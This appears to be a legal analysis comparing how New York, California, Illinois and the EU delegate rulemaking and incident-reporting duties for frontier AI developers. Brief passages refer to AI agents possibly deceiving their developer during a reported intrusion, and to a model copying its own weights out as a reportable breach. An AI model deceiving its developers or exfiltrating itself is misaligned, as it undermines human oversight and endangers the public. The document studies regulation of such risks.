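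*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is more worrying for New York. A California law required large social media companies to report to the Attorney General whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about such content. The Attorney General made the reports public. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because the reports weren't advertising and the law forced companies to express views on politically contentious questions.

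A developer would argue that catastrophic risk is just as contentious. Experts disagree about whether AI models could cause mass deaths, and a company might object to describing its product in those terms. The state would reply that the Act doesn't require a company to accept that description. Each developer chooses its own danger thresholds and may report that its model poses no such risk. When a developer reports what a test measured and whether safeguards were on at the time, it is stating facts about its own product.

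The state's reply is stronger for test scores than for predictions. It would be much weaker if DIGIT asked how a model handled "extremism" or "misinformation", because those categories caused trouble in *X Corp.* A rule should also not require developers to publish DIGIT's own opinion of their models.

Much would depend on which of three tests the court applied to the rule on publishing full evaluation results:

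| Test | What the state must show | Prospects for the evaluation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest and a rule narrowly tailored to it | Poor, because confidential filing would restrict speech less |
| Intermediate scrutiny | A substantial interest that the rule directly advances without restricting more speech than necessary | Uncertain, and dependent on evidence that publication itself improves safety |
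| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial information, a reasonable connection to a legitimate interest and no undue burden | Good, if developers can make redactions |

A 2009 decision by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, helps the state. The court applied *Zauderer* to New York City's calorie-count rule and upheld it, even though the city wanted to reduce obesity as well as prevent confusion. This suggests that a public-safety aim could also qualify. But a report on whether a model could help make a weapon is further removed from a sale than a menu is.

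### The AI cases of 2026

No one seems to have directly challenged the disclosure duties in California's SB 53, Illinois's SB 315 or the RAISE Act by the end of November 2026. The closest case concerns another California law, AB 2013, which requires companies to publish high-level summaries of the data used to train generative AI. Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025. According to National Law Review's *THE UNMAKING OF GROK* (2026), the company claims that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is unconstitutionally vague.

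A federal judge applied intermediate scrutiny and refused to block the law while the case continued, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. xAI wants strict scrutiny, while California wants a more lenient standard based on consumers' need for accurate information (Transformer, *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*). In its July brief, California called public transparency "an important governmental interest" (Weld, 2026, *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). A broad win for xAI could threaten the frontier laws too, though Transformer considers a win on the trade-secret or vagueness claims less dangerous to them.

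Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI at the hearing on 18 November and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Questions at a hearing don't reliably predict the result. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no published decision as of 28 November. Whatever the Ninth Circuit decides won't bind courts in New York, though they would certainly read it. Mother Jones' *Center for Investigative Reporting Files Brief in xAI's Lawsuit* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, are complying with AB 2013.

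xAI also sued Colorado in April 2026 over a law on AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. One of its arguments bears on delegation. Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, summarises its claim that the law was vague because it left key terms to later rules from the Attorney General. This would be a weak argument against the RAISE Act, which defines its main terms itself. A DIGIT rule explaining an unclear term would, if anything, make the Act easier to defend.

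### Why confidential reports are safer

A company that files a confidential report isn't forced to say anything to the public. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), an investment firm argued that having to file information about its holdings with the financial regulator was compelled speech. A federal appeals court rejected the challenge, stressing that the regulator was the only audience. The same reasoning would protect a requirement to file post-incident reports with DIGIT. Confidentiality also addresses much of the objection that reporting would expose trade secrets.

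A promise of confidentiality isn't a complete defence for a disclosure rule. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule requiring charities to tell the Attorney General who their major donors were. The state had promised to keep the filings confidential but accidentally put nearly 2,000 of them online, and it rarely used them to start investigations. The case concerned donors' freedom of association, which AI evaluation results don't usually involve, but the ruling still gives DIGIT good reason to store reports securely and collect only what it will use.

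DIGIT could also collect full evaluation results privately and publish its own findings in the annual report. The state would then be speaking for itself instead of compelling a developer to speak, although it would still have to leave out trade secrets. The findings could be hard to anonymise, since the market has only a few large developers and readers might easily guess which one a result came from.

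## How much did California and Illinois leave to their regulators?

California and Illinois gave their regulators much less rulemaking power than New York gave DIGIT. Neither state's frontier AI law has a general rulemaking clause. California's Office of Emergency Services can make regulations only on which federal reporting standards may replace the state's own, and Illinois's emergency management agency has a list of specific tasks. New York could probably adopt a rule requiring post-incident reports, but California and Illinois would each need a new statute to do so.

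### California's one power to make regulations

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) grants only one power to make regulations under its frontier AI provisions. Under section 22757.13, the Office of Emergency Services "may adopt regulations designating" federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that are equivalent to the state's incident-reporting duties. The office's other work is administrative. It runs a channel for incident reports and a confidential one for internal-use summaries, reviews developers' incident reports, and decides whether to pass them to other parts of government. From 1 January 2027, it must also give the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised information about incidents.

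The office's duty to set up a reporting channel probably implies a power to settle practical details such as file formats, but that power would not extend to requiring a follow-up report. SB 53 makes amended reports optional, and the legislature knew how to authorise regulations when it wanted them. The office could not impose the requirement through guidance either, because California's Administrative Procedure Act forbids agencies to enforce a general requirement that they should have adopted as a regulation but didn't (an "underground regulation").

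California developers have more control over their filing dates too. A large developer can replace the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries with another reasonable one by telling the office in writing, while in New York and Illinois the regulator has to agree to the change.

The legislature also kept the power to decide which companies the law covers. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify this. It must also follow any definition in federal law or regulations, as far as that fits the Act's purposes.

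Only the legislature can put the department's recommendations into effect, as with DIGIT's in New York. The department's task also doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, whereas the regulators in New York and Illinois can use their annual reports to recommend any change to their state's Act.

### What SB 1047 and earlier drafts of SB 53 would have delegated

A year earlier, California's legislature had voted to delegate much more. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations by January 2027, and every year after that, to update the computing thresholds that determined which models the bill covered. The agency would also have set binding audit requirements. A new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve its regulations.

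According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), Newsom stressed in his veto that regulation must rest on empirical evidence and be able to evolve with the technology. An agency that can update thresholds every year is one way to achieve that, so his objection, if anything, favoured delegation and does not explain why SB 53 delegated less.

The version of SB 53 that the Senate passed in May 2025 dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, so it had no thresholds for a regulator to update. A later draft added the transparency duties and let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation. According to a letter from the bill's sponsors, reproduced in the floor analysis, the Attorney General could include only "well-resourced" developers at the frontier and would have had to ask the legislature for a new law to cover anyone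 else.

The Attorney General seems to have lost this power in the amendments of 5 September 2025, a week before the Assembly passed the bill. The floor analysis describes the amended bill, under which the Department of Technology only makes recommendations. But it also reprints a statement from the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, which still says that the Attorney General can adjust the bill's scope, presumably because nobody had updated it.

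Neither the analysis's account of the amendments nor the Act's findings explains the change. The report from Newsom's working group recommended mechanisms to adapt thresholds over time, so the change did not come from there. Several factors that the Department of Technology must consider match the sponsors' description of the report, so the legislature appears to have kept the criteria but taken back the power to decide.

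Cost may have played a part. The state's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, expected to need eight more staff and about $2 million a year, and said it could not absorb the cost. But most of that work would have been receiving reports, investigating and enforcing, so cost better explains why incident reports now go to the Office of Emergency Services than why the legislature took back control of the definitions.

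### California's auditor laws of September 2026

Two newer California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with the people who audit AI systems. Both became law on 9 September 2026. Only AB 1405 expressly adds a power to make regulations, and neither adds to the reports that the Office of Emergency Services can require from developers.

SB 813 gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to convene working groups, publish its criteria on its website and revise them regularly. It doesn't mention adopting regulations. If the agency treats its criteria as binding on every applicant, a rejected applicant might argue that the criteria are an underground regulation.

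An earlier version of SB 813 went further. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a commission would have written standards for assessing AI systems, including a "minimum compliance standard". The final law has no such commission, although the summary that GovBuddy prints above the enacted text still describes one that adopts regulations. The law also states that it doesn't require any developer to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit.

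Under AB 1405, the same agency must set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that, only registered auditors may conduct the kind of audit the law covers. According to the Legislative Counsel's summary, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency may adopt regulations "reasonably necessary" to carry out the law. This power is fairly broad, but it concerns auditors. A regulation could probably specify what an auditor must disclose about its clients, but it could not require OpenAI or Anthropic to hire an auditor, because nothing in the summary suggests that the law requires audits.

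MLex (2026) called the two laws a first step towards future auditing requirements. That is fair, because California will have a register of auditors and a way of recognising expertise before it has a frontier AI law that requires an audit. Illinois has required audits before setting up either.

### Illinois: specific tasks and no general clause

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, has nothing like section 1429 of New York's Act. It never authorises the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security to make rules. It gives the agency these tasks instead:

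- setting up channels for incident reports and internal-use summaries, in consultation with the Attorney General;
- agreeing to alternative schedules for those summaries;
- prescribing the form and contents of the disclosure statement;
- estimating the cost of administering the Act and charging each large developer its share;
- imposing a penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, on developers that fail to file the statement or to correct false information;
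- designating equivalent federal standards on its website;
- reporting every year from January 2029, with any changes to the Act that it recommends.

Some of these tasks leave the agency real discretion. The disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the Agency", almost the same phrase as in New York's law, so the same dispute could arise over whether the form may include safety questions. It would come up more often in Illinois, because developers there renew their statements every year.

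The agency could look for a general rulemaking power in its other statutes, but a power to prepare for emergencies would be a weak basis for new reporting duties, particularly when the legislature set out the agency's work on AI task by task. Illinois's Administrative Procedure Act also requires agencies to adopt rules for contested hearings, so the agency may have to make some before it can impose the daily penalty. Those rules would cover how hearings are run and wouldn't add reporting duties.

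An earlier Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), was closer to California's law. Introduced in February by Senator Mary Edly-Allen, it would have had the state's technology department recommend updates to definitions and standards. SB 315 omits that role and lets the emergency management agency recommend changes to any part of the Act. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that Edly-Allen filed the first floor amendment on 11 May and that the bill had passed both houses by 29 May, with a House vote of 110 to 0. This quick passage may explain some of the unresolved details in the audit and federal-equivalence provisions.

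### The Illinois audits as a test

The annual audits show what happens when a legislature creates a complicated duty without giving anyone a clear power to fill in the details. The statute is fairly specific about some things and leaves others open:

| Subject | What the Act settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Large developers must retain an auditor annually from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after first qualifying if that is later | When the auditor must finish, and what period the audit covers |
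| Competence | The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety | How much experience is enough, and who checks |
| Independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the results | Whether consulting work or shares in an investment fund count as a financial interest |
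| Standards | "Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" | Which standards those are |
| Scope | Compliance with Section 10, which includes frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries | How many failures are consistent with having "substantially complied" |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents | When a developer's security conditions become an obstruction |
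| Published results | A high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report, within 30 days of receiving it | What the summary must contain |

The most serious gap is the lack of clear standards. The phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" comes from financial auditing, where professional bodies write the standards. Frontier AI safety has no comparably settled set, and California's SB 813 sets up working groups to help identify suitable ones.

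One auditor might read a developer's policies and interview its staff, while another repeats a sample of the developer's tests for dangerous capabilities. Both could claim to follow best practice, and both might conclude that the developer had substantially complied. The Act requires each auditor to describe its methods, so a careful reader could see that the second audit was more thorough, but no provision requires the first auditor to do more.

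Under SB 1047, a California agency would have settled such questions with binding regulations. In Illinois, the developer and its auditor answer them first. The emergency management agency could publish advice, which a cautious developer would probably follow, but the Act does not make it binding. If the Attorney General thinks an audit was inadequate, he can sue for a fine, and the court would have to decide what the standards require.

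The Act also sets no date for the auditor's report. It requires a developer to "annually retain" an auditor, so a company that hired its first auditor in December 2028 could argue that it had complied for that year, and the public might not see the results until well into 2029. Some delay makes sense, because the duty to have a framework also begins on 1 January 2028 and an audit in the first weeks would have little to examine.

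The audit doesn't directly cover incident reporting either, because the 72-hour deadline is in Section 15, not Section 10. An auditor would check whether the company followed the incident procedures in its framework, but the Act doesn't require the auditor to check whether every report reached the state on time.

The Act also leaves unclear how much of the audit report the state will see. Developers send the state a redacted copy, and the Act again allows redactions when officials request access. Yet its public-records exemption covers "any unredacted version" that the agency or the Attorney General holds. The drafters may have expected officials to obtain the full report, but the Act doesn't clearly let them demand it.

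### How federal equivalence designation works

All three legislatures did delegate one similar decision. If the federal government introduces its own incident-reporting standard, each state's regulator can let developers follow it instead of the state's requirements. The procedure has these steps:

1. The regulator identifies a federal law, regulation or guidance document with standards for reporting critical safety incidents that are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter. The document must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to require reports to the state.
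2. The regulator designates the document. California and New York do this by regulation, while Illinois does it on the agency's website.
3. A developer that wants to use the federal standard declares this to the regulator. Other developers continue to follow state law.
4. The state treats the developer as complying with the state duty to the extent that it meets the federal standard.
5. If the developer fails to meet the federal standard, it violates the state law.
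6. The arrangement ends if the developer withdraws its declaration. California and New York must also revoke the designation if the federal document stops meeting the conditions.

Declaring an intention to use a federal standard can make a developer's position worse. Suppose the standard requires reports within 48 hours, and a developer that has made this declaration reports after 60 hours. Without the declaration, it would have met New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day one, but now it has violated both states' laws. The declaration does let the developer follow one reporting procedure instead of several.

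The states could also disagree about the same federal document. For example, a 10-day federal deadline would be stricter than California's ordinary deadline, but New York and Illinois could hardly treat it as equivalent to their 72-hour deadlines. Developers would then have a federal option only in California.

### Where the three designation powers differ

New York's version has the narrowest effect. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a designated standard replaces only the state's 72-hour report and 24-hour emergency warning. Developers must also send DIGIT a copy of each federal incident report when they send it to federal authorities. California and Illinois don't require copies. If every developer there switched to a federal standard, those states could stop receiving incident reports unless federal officials shared them.

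Illinois's version could have a much larger effect because a developer that follows a designated federal standard counts as complying with "this Act", not only with its incident-reporting section. Read literally, this wording could let the standard replace the published framework, the transparency reports and even registration.

The words "to the extent" support a narrower reading, under which meeting a federal reporting standard satisfies only the matching state duty. This reading makes more sense, because the legislature probably did not mean to let a federal incident form replace a public safety framework. But developers could still argue for the broader reading, and the agency has no clear power to settle the question with a binding rule.

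Illinois may have added an audit condition because the federal document could replace so much. The document must require independent audits of a developer's catastrophic-risk assessments and its incident reporting, with requirements at least substantially equivalent to those in the Illinois Act. But Illinois itself doesn't require an audit of incident reporting, so a federal standard that copied its audit provision exactly could fail the condition.

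The Illinois provision has two further problems. First, the agency "shall" designate one or more federal documents, although there may be none that qualify. The agency can't sensibly be in breach for failing to designate something that doesn't exist. Second, the Act requires the agency to update its website if a designated document no longer meets the conditions, but the developer's protection lasts until the developer withdraws. A developer could claim that it was still protected after the agency had removed the document. The agency would have the better argument, which is that the protection applies only to a "designated" standard.

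Illinois can act faster than the other two states. Under the Illinois Act, the state only has to change a web page to adopt or revoke a designation, while New York would normally have to go through its notice-and-comment procedure each time.

### Could the White House accord qualify?

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

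The document's voluntary status wouldn't necessarily disqualify it in California or New York. Both states can designate guidance, which is nonbinding, and the document only has to "state" standards, not impose them. Once a developer declared that it would follow those standards, state law would make them enforceable against it, so a developer could be sued in New York over a promise that has no legal force at the federal level.

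But the accord almost certainly fails on other grounds. An agreement between a president and six companies is not a law or a regulation, and calling it a guidance document would be a stretch. A federal agency could fix that by publishing the terms as guidance. The larger problem is that the reported commitments concern how companies supervise themselves. They do not define a reportable incident or set a deadline for reporting one, so a state would have nothing to compare with its own reporting duties.

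Illinois's condition is that the federal document "requires" audits, so a voluntary accord doesn't meet it by including an external auditor. A federal agency that wanted all three states to accept its standard would need to define incidents at least as broadly as the states do, set a deadline of about 72 hours, keep the 24-hour emergency warning and require independent audits.

### Where federal preemption stands

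A state can choose to accept a federal standard through equivalence designation, whereas preemption means federal law overrides state law whether or not the state agrees. Congress could use preemption to displace some or all of the three Acts.

It doesn't appear to have done so by the end of November 2026. In February, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) described California and New York as aligning their laws without a federal framework. It argued that developers did not yet face the substantial extra compliance burden that supporters of preemption had predicted. When Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July, he said that Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling" to pass similar legislation, according to Capitol News Illinois. New York was still preparing to enforce its law in November.

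The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, an encyclopedia article, notes that the president signed an executive order on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directed the US Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Federal Communications Commission's chairman to start a proceeding on whether to adopt a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

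A president can't cancel a state statute by executive order. The task force would have to persuade a court that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or with existing federal law. The Commission can preempt state law only within the powers Congress has given it, and its authority over communications probably doesn't extend to safety reports from AI developers.

If Congress acted, the effect on state rules would depend on how it wrote the law. A law displacing the whole RAISE Act would also end DIGIT's rules, because the Act authorises them. A narrower law might set a federal minimum and let states require more, in which case a New York rule on post-incident reports could stay in force. If Congress instead set a maximum, that rule would be among the first displaced, because it goes beyond the duties the states share. A federal law that dealt only with incident reporting might leave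 the frameworks and the Illinois audits in place.

California's SB 53 says that it doesn't apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, which mostly restates what the Constitution already requires. It also doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal government entity. A defence contract that prohibited a company from revealing an incident in a classified system might therefore override the duty to report it to California, without any decision by Congress. The New York and Illinois Acts have no such exception, although other federal law might protect the classified information.

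### The three states' delegated powers compared

New York's general rulemaking clause is the largest difference between the three Acts, but not the only one.

| Subject | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| General power to implement the Act by rule | None in the Act | Yes | None in the Act |
| Additional reporting or publication | No power | Office "may consider" it | No express power |
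| Federal equivalence designation | Optional, by regulation | Optional, by regulation | Mandatory in wording, on a website |
| What a federal standard replaces | Incident-reporting duties | Incident-reporting duties, with copies to the state | Compliance with "this Act", to an unclear extent |
| Changes to the Act | Department of Technology recommends updates to three definitions | Office can recommend any change | Agency can recommend any change |
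| Internal-use summary schedule | Developer chooses a reasonable alternative | Developer requests an alternative and the office must agree | Developer proposes an alternative and the agency must agree |
| Registration form | No registration | Office decides the form and required information | Agency decides the form and required information |
| Administrative costs | No charge to developers | Department divides costs among large developers | Agency estimates costs and charges large developers |
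| Audits of developers | Not required, though another agency may regulate auditors | Not required | Required from 2028, with no express power to set standards |

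## How does the European Union fill in its rules for general-purpose AI?

The European Union lets its regulator amend parts of its AI statute that no US state regulator can amend in its own, but the deadlines for reporting serious incidents come from a voluntary code. The EU AI Act, adopted in June 2024, covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It puts extra duties on providers of the most capable models, those "with systemic risk". A provider is the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office.

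### Five ways to add detail

The Act's rules for these models can gain detail through five kinds of document:

| Instrument | Who writes it | Does it bind? | Who can block it? | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | Commission, after consulting national experts | Yes, and it can amend parts of the Act | European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments | Computing threshold unchanged as of 27 July 2026 |
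| Implementing act | Commission | Yes | A committee of national representatives | Set up a scientific panel in March 2025 |
| Guidelines | Commission | No | Nobody has a veto | Published in July 2025 |
| Training-data template | AI Office | Yes, because the Act requires providers to use it | Nobody has a veto | Published in July 2025 |
| Code of practice | Independent experts whom the Commission appoints | No | The Commission can find it inadequate | Published in July 2025 and assessed as adequate |

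An implementing act sets uniform conditions for applying a law without changing the law. The committee can block one if at least 55 percent of member states, representing 65 percent of the EU's population, vote against it. Parliament can complain that the Commission has exceeded its powers but cannot veto the act.

The Commission's guidelines resemble the guidance that DFS has issued in New York. For instance, the Commission's guidelines explain how a company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission is likely to follow its own interpretation of the Act, but only the EU's courts can settle what the Act means.

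The template is short but has legal force. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, providers must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content "according to a template provided by the AI Office". The template determines how much detail is sufficient. For example, a provider that collected text from the web must generally list the top 10 percent of the domains it used, by amount of content taken. In New York, a form that demanded this much might count as a rule that DIGIT had not properly proposed. The AI Office avoids this problem because the legislature told it to write the template and told companies to follow it.

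### The delegated powers in Articles 51 to 53

Four delegated powers concern general-purpose models:

- Article 51(3) covers the thresholds for systemic risk and the benchmarks and indicators used to assess it.
- Article 52(4) covers Annex XIII, the criteria for designating a model individually, as Hannes Snellman, a law firm, reproduces it.
- Article 53(5) covers methods for measuring certain things that providers must document, such as computing and energy use, so that their figures are comparable.
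- Article 53(6) covers Annexes XI and XII, which list what providers must document for regulators and for businesses that build on their models.

The last of these is closest to DIGIT's disputed power over additional disclosure. If the Commission wanted every provider to record whether a model's safeguards were on during testing, it could try to add that requirement to Annex XI. The Act expressly lets the Commission amend the annex "in light of evolving technological developments". But providers give this documentation to regulators on request and don't have to publish it.

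According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. This is a tenth of the fixed threshold in the three US state laws, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would fall under the EU presumption but outside all of them.

A provider must notify the AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, but it can contest the presumption by arguing that its model "exceptionally does not present systemic risks", as Pinsent Masons explains. The Commission can reject a poorly supported argument. It can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. In *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission gave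 the number of users and access to tools as examples of what it would consider.

Article 51(3) provides that the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds when necessary for them to reflect the state of the art. Pinsent Masons calls this a statutory duty, though the Commission itself judges whether a change is necessary. The official text as of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25, although computing power has become cheaper and training methods more efficient since 2024. Cheaper computing is a reason to raise the threshold because it brings more companies over it, but better training methods are a reason to lower it because they let developers build dangerous models with less computing. The Commission could also add a second threshold based on something other than computing.

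### How Parliament and the Council keep control

Suppose the Commission wanted to raise the presumption's threshold to 10^26 operations by delegated act. Under Article 97 of the AI Act, it would first have to consult experts chosen by each member state. If it then adopted the act on 1 February 2027, it would have to notify Parliament and the Council at once, and both would have until 1 May to object. Either could extend the period to 1 August. The act would enter into force if neither objected in that period, or could do so earlier if both confirmed that they had no objection.

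Either Parliament or the Council can stop the act by objecting. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, currently 361 of 720, and the Council needs a qualified majority of governments. Neither can amend the act, so members who wanted a threshold of 5 × 10^25 would have to reject an act that set it at 10^26 and hope that the Commission adopted another.

Parliament and the Council can also revoke the power itself at any time, although acts already in force would remain in force. The power lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically unless one of them opposes the renewal. The Commission must report on its use of the power at least nine months before the period ends, so by about the end of October 2028.

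New York's legislators have weaker control over DIGIT's rules, since they would ordinarily have to pass a law to stop one. But the EU's stronger control makes its process slower. Article 97 has no emergency procedure, so the Commission couldn't immediately lower the threshold after an alarming incident, whereas DIGIT might adopt an emergency rule. The Commission could only designate individual models.

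### What has to stay in the legislation

The EU's treaties also limit what legislators may delegate. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows delegated acts only to supplement or amend "non-essential elements" of a law. The legislature must decide the essential elements itself and define the objectives, content, scope and duration of any power it delegates. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, invokes the same rule for the new powers it creates.

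The EU's Court of Justice explained in *Parliament v Council* (2012) that an element is essential if it requires political choices that belong to the legislature. The Court annulled detailed rules on intercepting ships at sea because they gave border guards coercive powers over people on board, and deciding the extent of those powers meant weighing conflicting interests. The reasoning resembles that in *Boreali*, New York's smoking case, although the European rule comes from a treaty and the New York rule from the separation of powers in the state constitution.

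The computing threshold probably counts as non-essential, even though it affects which companies have extra duties. Article 51(1) contains the political choice that highly capable models need closer supervision. The number only creates a presumption, and the Act specifies why the Commission may change it. Raising it from 10^25 to 10^26 should therefore withstand a legal challenge. A delegated act that lowered it far enough to catch ordinary research models would be vulnerable to one, because the threshold would no longer single out the most advanced models.

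None of the delegated powers covers Article 55, which contains the incident-reporting duty. So the Commission can't use a delegated act to decide how many days a company has to report.

### One duty, from statute to detail

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures. They must also inform national authorities where appropriate. The Act doesn't set a deadline in days. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on serious incidents in September, but it covers a separate duty for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and expressly excludes Article 55.

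The missing detail is in the safety and security chapter of the code of practice. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the shortest deadline, two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The full set, in Commitment 9, is as follows:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
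| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the copying of model weights out of the company, by a person or by the model itself | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of EU duties protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The period begins when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The code allows for exceptional circumstances. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* mistakenly attributes the two-day and five-day limits to the AI Act itself. The Act's own limits of 2, 10 and 15 days apply to high-risk systems. The code's limits seem to be based on those, with the five-day category added, which would explain the odd result that a company has longer to report a death than a cyberattack.

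The initial report must cover seven matters, as far as the company knows them:

1. when the incident began and ended;
2. the harm and who suffered it;
3. the chain of events that led to it;
4. the model involved;
5. the available material showing the model's involvement;
6. what the company has done or plans to do;
7. what it recommends that the authorities do.

Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days after resolution. The later reports must add a root-cause analysis that covers the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. They must also describe related patterns from monitoring, such as near misses. Companies must keep the records for at least five years.

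New York would need a DIGIT rule to require follow-up reports like these. The code also makes a serious cyberattack reportable whether or not AI agents deceived their developer, which was the uncertain question in New York about the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI signed the code in 2025 and linked the intrusion to its agents on 20 July 2026. If the code covered the model involved and the breach was serious, OpenAI's initial report was due by 25 July, and an update was due by 22 August if the incident was still unresolved.

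Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* criticises the code for leaving open the criteria for reporting serious incidents. A company may not know how bad a breach has to be before it counts as "serious". Under the code, reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* doubts whether that will hold in practice. A report that explains which safeguard failed could help the Commission build a case.

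### Signing and not signing

A company that doesn't sign the code still has to comply with Article 55. It must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission decides whether they are good enough. According to the July 2025 guidelines, the Commission expects the company to explain how its measures compare with those in an adequate code, for example through a gap analysis. The company may also receive more requests for information than those that signed. Meta announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

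Signing doesn't guarantee compliance either. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" that a company has met its obligations under the Act.

Suppose two companies each discover on 1 March 2027 that someone has used their model to break into a bank, and each reports it on 9 March. Only one of them has signed the code. The signatory has missed the code's five-day deadline, but that isn't in itself a violation of the Act. For both companies, the legal question is whether eight days was an undue delay. The signatory will find it slightly harder to argue that it wasn't, because it had agreed that five days was achievable. The other company can argue for a longer period, but the Commission will probably use the code as its starting point.

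If the intruder was caught before doing any harm, the second company could argue that it had nothing to report, an argument the signatory gave up, at least in practice. The Act's definition of a serious incident lists death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental-rights duties, but not cybersecurity breaches. The Commission might answer that the theft of customer data infringes fundamental rights, but this would be much harder to show if the intruder took nothing.

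Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that violate these duties up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must take commitments under the code into account when setting a fine. New York goes further on this point, because breaking a framework is itself a ground for a fine.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Its postponement of the duties for high-risk systems drew most of the attention. For general-purpose models, the law didn't change the computing threshold or the four delegated powers, but it weakened the code's potential legal status.

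The old Article 56(6), as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, let the Commission approve a code of practice by implementing act and give it "general validity" across the EU. The Commission apparently never did this for the general-purpose AI code, and the new law removes the option. In the law's preamble, the European Parliament and Council reasoned that formal approval wasn't strictly necessary because codes have limited legal effect and don't create a presumption of conformity. European harmonised standards do create that presumption, and providers may rely on the code only until such a standard is available.

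The Omnibus also changed who assesses the code. The AI Office used to do this jointly with the AI Board, a body of national representatives. The Commission now does it, and must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. This makes little difference to the existing code, which received a positive assessment in 2025, as Faegre Drinker (2026) notes. But it would matter if national governments thought a revised version was too weak, because their representatives could now only advise on the assessment.

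The drafters overlooked Article 53(4) when they made this change. It still refers to providers who don't adhere to an "approved" code, although nobody can now approve one. The preamble suggests that a code only needs to be assessed as adequate, which is the sensible reading.

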